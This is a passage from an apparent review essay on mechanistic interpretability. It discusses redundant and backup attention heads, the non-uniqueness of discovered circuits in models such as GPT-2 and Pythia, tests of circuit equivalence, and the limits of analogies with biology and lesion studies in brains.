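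A compact decomposition is therefore weak evidence for modules unless it also predicts something the method did not optimise for. Li and Subramani's neuron results partly meet this standard, because the neurons were chosen for their importance to one task and ablating them did much less harm to others. This is evidence that ordinary models have specialised parts, but it doesn't show that those parts interact mainly with one another. Reuse is also low, so most of the parts change from one example to the next.

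## Redundant routes and when two circuits are the same

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each supply the whole signal that a model needs for some answer, and the answer can't rise above full strength. If $a$ and $b$ are the heads' outputs, each between 0 and 1, the strength of the answer is

$$y = \min(a + b,\ 1).$$

In a normal run both heads output 1, so their sum is 2 and $y$ is 1. Removing A leaves $y = \min(0 + 1,\ 1) = 1$, and removing B does the same. Removing both gives $y = 0$. An experimenter who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although $y$ depends on the pair.

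Craver's original test, mutual manipulability, excludes both heads for the same reason. It requires that some change to the part change the behaviour of the whole, and while B outputs 1, no value of $a$ between 0 and 1 changes the answer. The revised test by Craver and colleagues doesn't settle whether the heads are components, because a part that fails it may still be one. Baumgartner and Casini's definition counts both heads as components, as it does both kidneys, because once either head is off, the answer depends on the other.

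Patching in the opposite direction does find the heads. If the experimenter starts from a run in which both heads output 0, restoring either one brings back the full answer. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, whose parts act one after another, breaking a normal run was more informative. Gradient-based scores miss both heads because the function is flat when the sum is 2.

Ablating heads in pairs would reveal this case, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. But it would still miss three heads that can each do the whole job, and there are 487,344 triples to test.

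### Parts that take over when others fail

Backup heads work only when other heads fail. To represent one in the toy case, let $b = 1 - a$, so that B outputs 0 while A works and 1 when A stops. Removing A, B or both still gives 1, 1 and 0, so ablation results alone can't distinguish two parallel heads from one head with a backup. The experimenter also has to record the heads' activity in a run without ablation, where a parallel head is active and a backup is silent.

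*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the backup name movers in the IOI circuit as largely inactive until someone ablates the main name movers. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported a broader version of this behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect. When they ablated an important head or layer, other components took over its function.

Routes can also run in parallel. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues of step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways wrote the answer to the residual stream at the same time. Each pathway drew on a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning the model had already produced.

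Some compensation may not need a backup component. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. If a stream has two perpendicular contributions of size 3 and 4, its length is 5, and the larger contribution has size 4/5 = 0.8 after rescaling. Without the smaller one, the length is 4 and the remaining contribution has size 4/4 = 1. An observer might mistake this increase for a backup route switching on.

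Whether a backup head belongs to the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. A backup head that was inactive on a particular prompt did not help produce "Mary" there, but it does help explain how the model can name the right person even after damage. Wang and colleagues' criteria reflect this difference, since their circuit needed the backup heads for completeness but not for faithfulness. Someone who wants to remove an ability from a model needs the circuit that includes the backup heads.

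### Every explanation of a tiny network

Redundancy is one reason a behaviour may have several adequate circuits. To find out how many there can be, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

They searched this network in two ways:

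- *Circuit first.* They ran every possible subgraph on its own and kept those that made no errors. There were 85. They then looked for every consistent way to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.
- *Algorithm first.* They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for sets of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

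One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of two binary inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if only 0 counts as "off", and AND if both 0 and 1 count as "off".

Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations in the circuit-first search from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that unused capacity is part of the cause. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

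These counts overstate how many mechanisms a network has. The circuit-first search accepted any subgraph that made no errors, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. OR and AND are both partial descriptions of a neuron with three output values, and a description that kept all three would remove the need to choose between them. The experiments still show that perfect accuracy, and even perfect agreement under interventions, is not enough to single out one explanation.

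### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a similar result for a pretrained language model. The method finds one circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit has to perform the task with all other edges set to zero. For IOI in GPT-2, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one. On eight other benchmark tasks, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

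These two circuits are not parallel routes like heads A and B. Removing the first from the model lowers accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges are still there. An independent second route should have kept working. (The search favoured circuits whose removal does this much damage.)

A bottleneck could explain the result. If heads A and B both send their output through a third component, C, then A with C is a sufficient circuit, and so is B with C. Removing either circuit removes C, which destroys the behaviour. So a sufficient circuit may not be the only one, even if removing it destroys the behaviour.

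The same study also found that 20 circuits for IOI had only 11 edges in common, or 0.15% of all the edges that any of them used. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents such small overlaps as evidence against a common core. Yet those 11 edges alone were enough to give the right answer on more than 90% of prompts, so they are important even though they make up a small part of each circuit.

A search within the 11 edges found a three-edge circuit that was right on 86.7% of prompts. Its edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing these three edges from the IOI circuits already found lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. A new search that excluded the edges from the start found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when the researchers searched separately for each order of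 the names, they found good circuits that used none of the three. A circuit therefore needs these edges to handle both orders, but not to handle either one alone, which fits the two families of circuits that Franco and colleagues found.

The three-edge circuit may also solve the task in a way that the whole model doesn't. Wang and colleagues classified its only head as a negative name mover, a type of head that lowers the logits of names it attends to. Because nothing feeds its query or key, the head should attend to all positions about equally. It would then penalise "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. This is a conjecture, but it illustrates why a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

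The three edges don't behave like simple substitutes in the full model either. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges lie one after another on a single path, so they can't replace each other as A and B can. Accuracy so far below 50% also means that the damaged model picks the wrong name more often than the right one, so the cuts do more than remove information.

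### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

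Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with averages of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. The gap was small in every model but too consistent to be chance, so one could conclude that the models have partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

The researchers checked by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by one point. The band-specific edges were useful, but hardly more so for the words used to select them, a mismatch that Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization". These edges were also unstable, with only 1% appearing in all three runs.

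The circuits do share a core, in a loose sense. The edges that appeared in all five conditions retained 67% of the full circuits' accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model and only 14% in the largest. Using every edge that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the difference between that strict intersection and the full circuits, in every model above 70 million parameters. So a typical circuit contains most of the core, but leaves out some of it and uses other edges instead.

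Evaluating the strict intersection by nodes instead of edges would have hidden this. Keeping every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

In another test, they copied the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt to another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the prompt the state came from at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words came from the same frequency band. This worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so the result is better evidence that models represent the answer in a common form than that they reach it by the same steps.

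Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating groups of attention heads harmed only copying, and ablating MLP blocks harmed only the memorised rule. The circuits ACDC found for the two rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, but it might miss a subtler one, especially since ACDC keeps or deletes each edge at all token positions together.

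Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why circuits vary: the search is noisy, one mechanism contains several adequate subgraphs, or the model has several independent mechanisms. Their results support the first two, and they consider the third possible but unproven. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to exactly zero in 69 of the 75 cases, which counts against complete independence because no separate route could perform the task alone in those cases.

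### Disjoint groups of neurons

The same questions arise on a smaller scale in demonstrations with groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire published an example in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 selected neurons changes the answer to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many neurons such a change needs, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons so that all 4,096 subsets could be tested.

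The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that pushed the model towards the intermediate answer when their values were copied from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). Across three models of one to two billion parameters, patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching random neurons never did. On the *Lion King* question, patching four neurons was enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

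In 17 of the 28 successful cases, either of two non-overlapping subsets of neurons was enough to change the answer. Heads A and B are redundant in a different sense, because either head is enough to sustain the answer.

Two disjoint sets of neurons can each overturn a model's answer without being separate routes. Suppose each of 12 neurons can lower the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 4.5, any five neurons can overturn the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. A group of eight would then look indispensable only because the lead is larger.

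Yavuz's data fit this explanation. The neurons' effects were roughly additive. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory.

The study also shows that tests of transfer can mislead, because a group of neurons can transfer well by playing a general supporting role. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and doing so had nearly the same effect on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

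In the *Lion King* experiment, by contrast, the selected groups were specific to their questions. They worked on rephrasings, but they closed only about 10–20% of the lead on other two-step questions, compared with 150–190% on the questions they were selected for. One task can therefore involve different neurons for different facts even when its steps look the same.

### What it takes for two circuits to be the same

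Sharing edges is the simplest criterion for calling two circuits the same, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the copying experiment, circuits with different edges performed interchangeably, while Franco and colleagues found that the same head responded to different signals on different prompts. Comparing edges between separately trained models makes no sense, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and head 3 in one model need not correspond to head 3 in another.

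Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- *Function.* They do the same job.
- *Position.* They occupy the same layer, or a similar relative depth.
- *Development.* They form at a similar point in training.
- *Relations.* They interact with other parts in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
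- *Configuration.* They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimal standard and the others as further evidence. Models can match on one standard and differ on another, as illustrated by a study of 36 Pythia models, with nine differently initialised versions at each of four sizes. In almost all of them, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their layer varied. Trott identified these heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to predictions, so the experiment provides evidence about development and position but little about function.

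Olah and colleagues had raised the question earlier for vision models. In a 2020 essay, they conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and pointed to curve detectors in several image classifiers. If this held generally, researchers could catalogue circuits once and look for them in every new model. The circuits would match in what their features do and how those features relate, since two networks can build a curve detector from similar earlier features without having any weights in common.

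Counting two circuits as the same whenever they give the same answers is too permissive. One program can sort a list to check whether it contains each number from 1 to 10 once, while another looks for duplicates. They always agree, but most people would say they work differently. A stricter criterion requires the circuits to use the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test for a common algorithm without first working out what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they approximate the comparison as follows:

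1. For each of two models, make a variant by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model.
3. Repeat this $n$ times for both models, and let $s$ be the number of times the model's own variant is at least as close.
4. Compute the "congruity" score, $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

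Ten repetitions give 20 comparisons. If the model's own variant is closer in all 20, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If it is closer in only ten, the other model is as similar as a variant, and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on the task of checking a list of ten numbers, using six algorithms and 100 transformers per algorithm. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting-based algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting-based and counting-based ones. On IOI, scores averaged 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, 0.73 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

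The method still depends on circuit discovery, because the experimenter has to know which components lie outside the circuit to make a variant. A mistaken or non-unique circuit would lead to different variants. The result also depends on how abstractly one describes an algorithm. All models that solve a task are equivalent under the broadest description, but almost no two are equivalent under a description that includes every weight.

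Sameness can also be a matter of degree, even within one model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, doesn't decide which edges are in the circuit. Each edge $e$ gets a score for how much the performance measure $L$ changes when the edge is ablated:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, L(M_{\{e\}}(x),\, y) - L(M(x),\, y) \,\right],$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without the edge, and $y$ is the right answer for input $x$. Two such "soft circuits" are equivalent if the rank correlation between their scores reaches a chosen threshold. A model is stable on a task if its soft circuits for different kinds of example are similar enough on average.

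Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B as it added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 circuits belong to one family. At 0.6 there are about five families, with separate ones for sums whose first number is longer and sums whose second number is longer. Near 1, every combination has its own circuit. The number of addition circuits in the model therefore depends on the threshold. Similarity above a threshold is also not transitive, since circuit P can resemble Q, and Q can resemble R, while the similarity between P and R falls below the threshold.

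Some evidence suggests that these families reflect how the model adds. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, as one would expect if it handled the two orders differently. But the copying experiment is a reason for caution, because circuits that do the same thing could also produce different importance scores. Exchanging activations between the two kinds of sum would test this more directly.

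### An equivalence class or a stricter test

One response to non-uniqueness is to treat the whole class of adequate circuits as the real object and each discovered circuit as a sample from it. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their results this way and recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that most of them share. Sun and Toneva build the same idea into their definition by comparing sets of implementations. Differences caused by search order or the choice of example words then no longer matter.

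It is hard to decide what the members of the class must have in common. If they only need to give the right answers, the three-edge IOI circuit belongs to the class along with circuits that copy the right name, and researchers learn little from the class except that the model can do the task. Requiring the same internal steps makes the class more informative, but researchers have to choose how finely to describe those steps.

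The alternative is to tighten the criteria until only one circuit remains. Preferring the smallest circuit is unlikely to achieve this. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments the simplicity criterion still left more than one circuit. They are more hopeful about a stricter form of causal abstraction, which would have to account for every state of the network and justify each component it leaves out.

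Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, a stricter test, rules out a circuit that contains only head A and accepts the one with both heads. But it doesn't distinguish between the two disjoint circuits in Hadad and colleagues' XOR network. The nodes outside either circuit always cancel out, so setting some of a circuit's nodes to 0 has the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole network. Both circuits are therefore complete, and every node in each is necessary. Stricter requirements might eventually exclude one of them, but if a circuit must match the network under every possible intervention, only the whole network qualifies.

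Tightening the criteria makes sense as long as each new requirement reflects something people want to know, such as what the model will do after damage. If several circuits still meet all the requirements, choosing one would be arbitrary, and it is better to report the whole class. Méloux and colleagues note a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

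Having several circuits for the same task is a bigger problem if circuits are modules than if they are pathways. Two pathways can both be real, and they can share components. But claiming to have found *the* module for a task implies that no largely different set of parts qualifies equally well. To disable the behaviour in the toy case, an engineer would have to remove both A and B, unless all their output passes through C, in which case removing C would be enough.

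## What the comparison with biology supports and where it fails

Researchers who study circuits often describe their work as a kind of biology. If the comparison is good, biologists' long experience of telling parts apart could help settle where a circuit begins and ends. But researchers make at least three different comparisons, each of which needs its own evidence: with brains, with the networks of molecules inside cells, and with whole organisms that have an anatomy and an evolutionary history.

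### Brains, molecules and organisms

All three comparisons appear in Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note whose less familiar analogies Olah wants readers to take with "a big grain of salt". Olah used to think that artificial networks resembled brains only superficially, but stopped thinking so after repeatedly finding things in artificial networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains, such as neurons that respond to the same concept in pictures and in writing.

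The molecular comparison is with transcription networks, in which genes switch each other on and off. Biologists have found small wiring patterns, or motifs, that recur in these networks. In a toggle switch, two genes suppress each other while each keeps itself active. Olah sees the same pattern in the vision circuit for dog heads, where the chains for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other. Lindsey and colleagues found another motif, the coherent feedforward loop, in the Dallas graph, where "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

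A shared motif is fairly weak evidence. Biologists are interested in motifs that occur more often than expected by chance, but in a transformer almost every earlier part can feed every later one, so loops of this kind should be common anyway. Olah also warns that many standard methods for studying motifs assume sparse networks, and neural networks are not sparse by default.

In the comparison with organisms, interpretability researchers are like the first anatomists. Olah likens distinctive patterns of weights to tissues, specialised regions of a network to brain regions or perhaps organs, and features and circuits to tiny veins. Training corresponds to evolution, and the same features appear in separately trained networks, much as bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently. Olah adds that a recurring circuit is a more specific coincidence than a recurring ability, and may be closer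 to the same mutation arising several times.

These comparisons don't form a single analogy. In his note, Olah compares features sometimes to genes and sometimes to species competing for a niche. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, but warn against taking this literally because cells are well defined and features so far are not. So we can't take the sharp boundary of a cell from one comparison and the flow of a metabolic pathway from another, and conclude that circuits have both.

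A partial analogy can still be useful. Ross says scientists use analogies to carry knowledge from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one, to draw experts' attention to the features that matter for a question, and to suggest solutions to problems. One of Ross's examples is a group of inherited diseases in which a mutation blocks a step in a metabolic pathway. Material builds up before the block like traffic behind a closed road. Treatments include sending the material along a bypass, turning it into something harmless, reducing the supply, and providing the missing product from outside.

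Only some of this applies to a transformer. If an experimenter suppresses the "Texas" features, the "Dallas" features before them don't accumulate, because reading from the residual stream doesn't use up its contents and later layers can't affect earlier ones in the same pass. The experimenter can, in effect, supply the missing product by patching an activation back in. The pathway analogy is therefore useful for understanding the order of steps and how they connect, but unreliable for quantities.

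### Damaging models as strokes damage brains

The comparison with brains has produced the most experiments. Neurologists learned much of what they know about language in the brain from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damaging particular parts of a language model produced the same patterns, this would suggest the model divides up language in a similar way. Three teams tested this in 2026 and came to different conclusions.

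Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about one billion parameters each. They set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights to zero in one weight matrix of one layer at a time. Another language model then checked for symptoms of aphasia in 112,426 outputs and in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without aphasia.

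Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but in very different proportions. (Both columns below include some undamaged cases.)

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic content | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, and three did in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a rule for classical aphasia syndromes, but none of the 255 model texts did. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops and may explain part of the difference. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes reflect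 how the human brain is organised, and don't result from damage to just any language system.

The researchers found some division of labour inside the models. Damaging MLP blocks more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damaging attention had a relatively greater effect on fluency and word sounds. The two symptom profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the researchers deleted whole matrices. This difference is between two kinds of component and doesn't show that grammar or meaning is located in any bounded part.

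Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing a model with stroke patients. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They used patients' errors to predict how much damage each patient had in 24 regions of the left hemisphere. The data came from 214 patients who named pictures and 184 who completed sentences.
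2. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a model with 13 billion parameters, and gave the model the same tests.
3. They entered the model's errors into the formulas from step 1, which gave a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with those of five patients chosen at random.

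The prediction was closer to the matched patients than to the random ones in 67.1% of the conditions for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

This test is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. If someone invented a set of errors by hand, the formulas would still predict the damage typical of patients who make such errors, and the five most similar patients would tend to have that damage. A match above chance therefore mainly confirms that errors predict lesions in people. The same problem affects the finding that the formulas linked the model's errors of meaning to one set of brain regions and its errors of sound to another, because that link came from the patient data. Running the procedure on invented errors would show how much the model contributes.

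Fridriksson and colleagues report differences between the model and patients, such as far fewer sound errors in the model, and don't claim that models and brains share mechanisms. Models work with tokens rather than assembling words from sounds, so they have no obvious counterpart to the step that goes wrong in patients.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most direct search for localised functions. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and machine gibberish, and used it to choose which attention heads to ablate. They ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the model's story then resembled the target type. They then ablated heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half, and restored any heads that weren't needed. This worked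 in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 heads ablated, for example, one model could produce only fragments of the Cinderella story, though it still answered that it knew the story.

The researchers' further tests are evidence against their description of the results as discrete circuits for language functions. The sets of heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. When the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the target type reappeared in only one of 184 answers, although the models' language was still worse in general. The search had selected heads for their effect on one answer, so the new prompts are the better test of whether the heads have a function of their own. The results on those prompts are strong evidence against the idea that a set of heads works as a Broca module.

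Adding a direction to the residual stream worked better than ablating heads. The researchers calculated this direction as the average difference between a model's activations on patients' speech and on healthy speech. On new prompts, the classifier found the target type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 after heads were ablated in the same models. In these models, the difference between the two types is easier to find as a direction in the residual stream than as a set of components.

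The studies also differ on how the effect of damage depends on depth. Roll and colleagues found that early layers mattered most and that damage more than about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect. In Fridriksson and colleagues' model, the first five layers were fairly robust to damage. Yang and colleagues found that damaging early layers caused complete failures to respond. These teams used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so the results may be compatible. But they don't yet provide anything like a neurologist's map of which problems follow from damage to which regions.

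### Different parts for the same job

Biologists have long known that several structures in one organism can do the same thing. In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the word "degeneracy" for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Degeneracy differs from strict redundancy, in which the elements are copies. The genetic code is degenerate because different three-letter sequences can stand for the same amino acid.

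The best-known neural examples come from Eve Marder's work on the small circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In a 2004 paper, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one such circuit. Versions with very different connection strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm.

The simulated stomach circuits are a good precedent for separately trained models that behave alike but have different weights. They are less relevant to the many circuits that researchers extract from one model, because each simulated circuit has a single set of properties. Two circuits from the same language model may just be overlapping samples of one mechanism, as they seemed to be in the copying experiment.

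An experiment on mice offers a closer precedent for redundancy within one system. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The mice had to hold a planned movement in mind during a delay, and neurons in both halves of the brain were active while they waited. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the pattern hadn't recovered by the end of the delay. Each half could apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other.

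Hu and colleagues describe the mouse's two hemispheres as partly redundant modules. So redundancy alone doesn't count against modules, provided experimenters can identify each part separately and measure the coupling between them. Unlike the mouse's second hemisphere, a transformer's backup heads can't restore the damaged part itself.

Another of Hu and colleagues' examples shows that the effect of an intervention depends on how long it lasts. A zebra finch's song breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but it recovers in time if they destroy the region permanently. Sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that normally receive signals from the region, so the region seems more necessary than it is. Ablation in a language model resembles sudden silencing because the remaining weights do not adjust. To imitate a permanent lesion, researchers would have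 to delete a head, continue training, and see whether the ability comes back.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Neuroscientists disagree about what such interventions explain. In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin gives the example of a cat chasing a mouse. Many neuroscientists would call a circuit in the cat's brain necessary for the chase if silencing it stops the chase, and sufficient if stimulating it starts one. If it is both, they tend to regard the behaviour as explained.

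Gomez-Marin thinks that calling a circuit "necessary" or "sufficient" overstates what the experiment shows. It shows only that "it is sufficient for us to activate circuit X", given a cat with working legs, the right surroundings and a great deal of other brain activity. A light switch is sufficient to light a room in the same limited sense. A circuit may also be necessary only in the short term, since another might take over if the animal had more time. Such results also tend to be averages over many trials and animals, and may not hold for each one.

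All of this applies to transformer circuits. The IOI circuit, for example, is sufficient only while the MLP blocks are running, and it matches the model better on average than on individual prompts. Interpretability researchers have better ways to deal with the problem, since they can repeat a run exactly, list every condition they held constant, and say "necessary on these prompts when these average values replace the head's output" instead of "necessary".

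Better control also makes it possible to find out what one part of a circuit contributes. Neuroscientists would like to do this by holding the other parts of a brain circuit fixed, but *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) notes that they currently can't. In a transformer, researchers routinely use path patching to hold the other parts fixed.

Mace's other problem, that the same experimental result can fit several functions, remains. Researchers have silenced or stimulated the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, in mice that had learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. At least six proposed functions fit the results of such experiments. For example, the region might store the memory, or it might only hold an index to a memory stored elsewhere. Researchers make progress by designing experiments to distinguish between a few candidates. One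 team silenced the region at different stages and found that the mice needed it to form the memory, but not to recall it in the place where they had received the shocks. An ablation score for an attention head also fits many possible functions until someone tests specific alternatives.

Gomez-Marin complains more broadly that "to intervene is not to explain". In a quotation that supports the point, Richard Dawkins imagined a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, with every connection labelled, and said it would not amount to understanding because nobody could hold so much detail in mind. Researchers already have the equivalent of that diagram for any model whose weights they can read. Olah rightly counts this access as a major advantage over neuroscience, but researchers still need circuits because the full list of weights explains so little to a human reader.

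Hu and colleagues draw on the history of both fields to propose rules for moving from experiments to claims about mechanisms. Their starting point is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They then add five principles:

1. *Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.* In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read off what task an animal is doing after they exclude the neurons that individually respond to it. Looking only at single neurons would miss this.
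2. *Separate information that is present from information that the system uses.* Researchers can detect what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.
3. *Separate causal relevance from causal role.* An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does.
4. *Separate the roles of parts from their organisation.* The mouse experiment needed several combinations of silencing to reveal how the two hemispheres depended on each other.
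5. *Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit.* Separately trained sparse autoencoders may disagree about individual features but agree on the larger subspaces that contain them.

By these principles, the heads in the language-impairment study are causally relevant to one answer, but the study doesn't establish a role for them that holds on other prompts. The principles include no standard for how much evidence is enough at each step, and Hu and colleagues report no new experiment to test them. The principles are most useful for identifying which claim a result supports. For example, a high faithfulness score is evidence of relevance under the third principle, but not evidence of organisation.

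### No membranes and no cost for distance

A cell's membrane separates inside from outside regardless of how biologists study the cell. Attention heads and MLP blocks also have boundaries, because engineers built them in, but the mechanisms a model learns can cross them. In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, a single learned mechanism spanned several heads.

Anything that enters or leaves a membrane-bound compartment must cross the membrane. Nothing in a transformer encloses a circuit in this way, which removes one reason to expect circuits to be modules. A circuit can still be a mechanism or a pathway, since many biological mechanisms and pathways cross membranes.

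Brains also have a physical reason to keep most connections short, because long nerve fibres take up space and use energy. This favours clusters of parts that mainly connect to each other. In a transformer, a connection that skips many layers takes no more computation than one between adjacent layers, and the heads within a layer have no spatial arrangement. An experimenter who ablates a set of heads therefore has to choose each one, whereas a stroke damages whatever tissue lies close together.

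Training can, however, include a penalty on connections. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse training did something similar and produced much smaller circuits. This supports the idea that limiting connections makes circuits more compact. It also suggests that we shouldn't expect ordinary models, which are trained without such strict limits, to have circuits as compact as the comparison with the brain implies.

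Hormone signalling is a near counterpart in biology to the residual stream, which almost everything in the model writes to and reads from. A hormone travels through the blood to most of the body but acts only on cells with a suitable receptor, much as a head picks up only the directions that its matrices read. Ross includes hormone signalling among biological pathways, and nobody thinks that one hormone's pathway must contain all the blood or every organ the blood reaches. A circuit can therefore be called a pathway even if it uses a shared channel. The shared channel is still a problem for the claim that a circuit has a narrow interface, because any part that can read the stream is a possible point of contact.

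### One pass through the layers

A toggle switch in a cell works by feedback. The two genes act on each other repeatedly until one is on and the other off, and the cell can stay in that state for a long time. The dog-head circuit has the same wiring, but each round of inhibition takes place in a different layer, between different neurons, and the process ends after the last layer. Olah acknowledges this by calling the motif "unrolled" in time.

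This affects how researchers count parts. A gene that acts at ten moments is one component of a biological mechanism. Ten neurons in ten layers that each perform one round of the same process could count as one part spread over the network or as ten parts, and the comparison with biology doesn't show which count is right. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder merged the chain of "Copenhagen" features, which treats them as one part.

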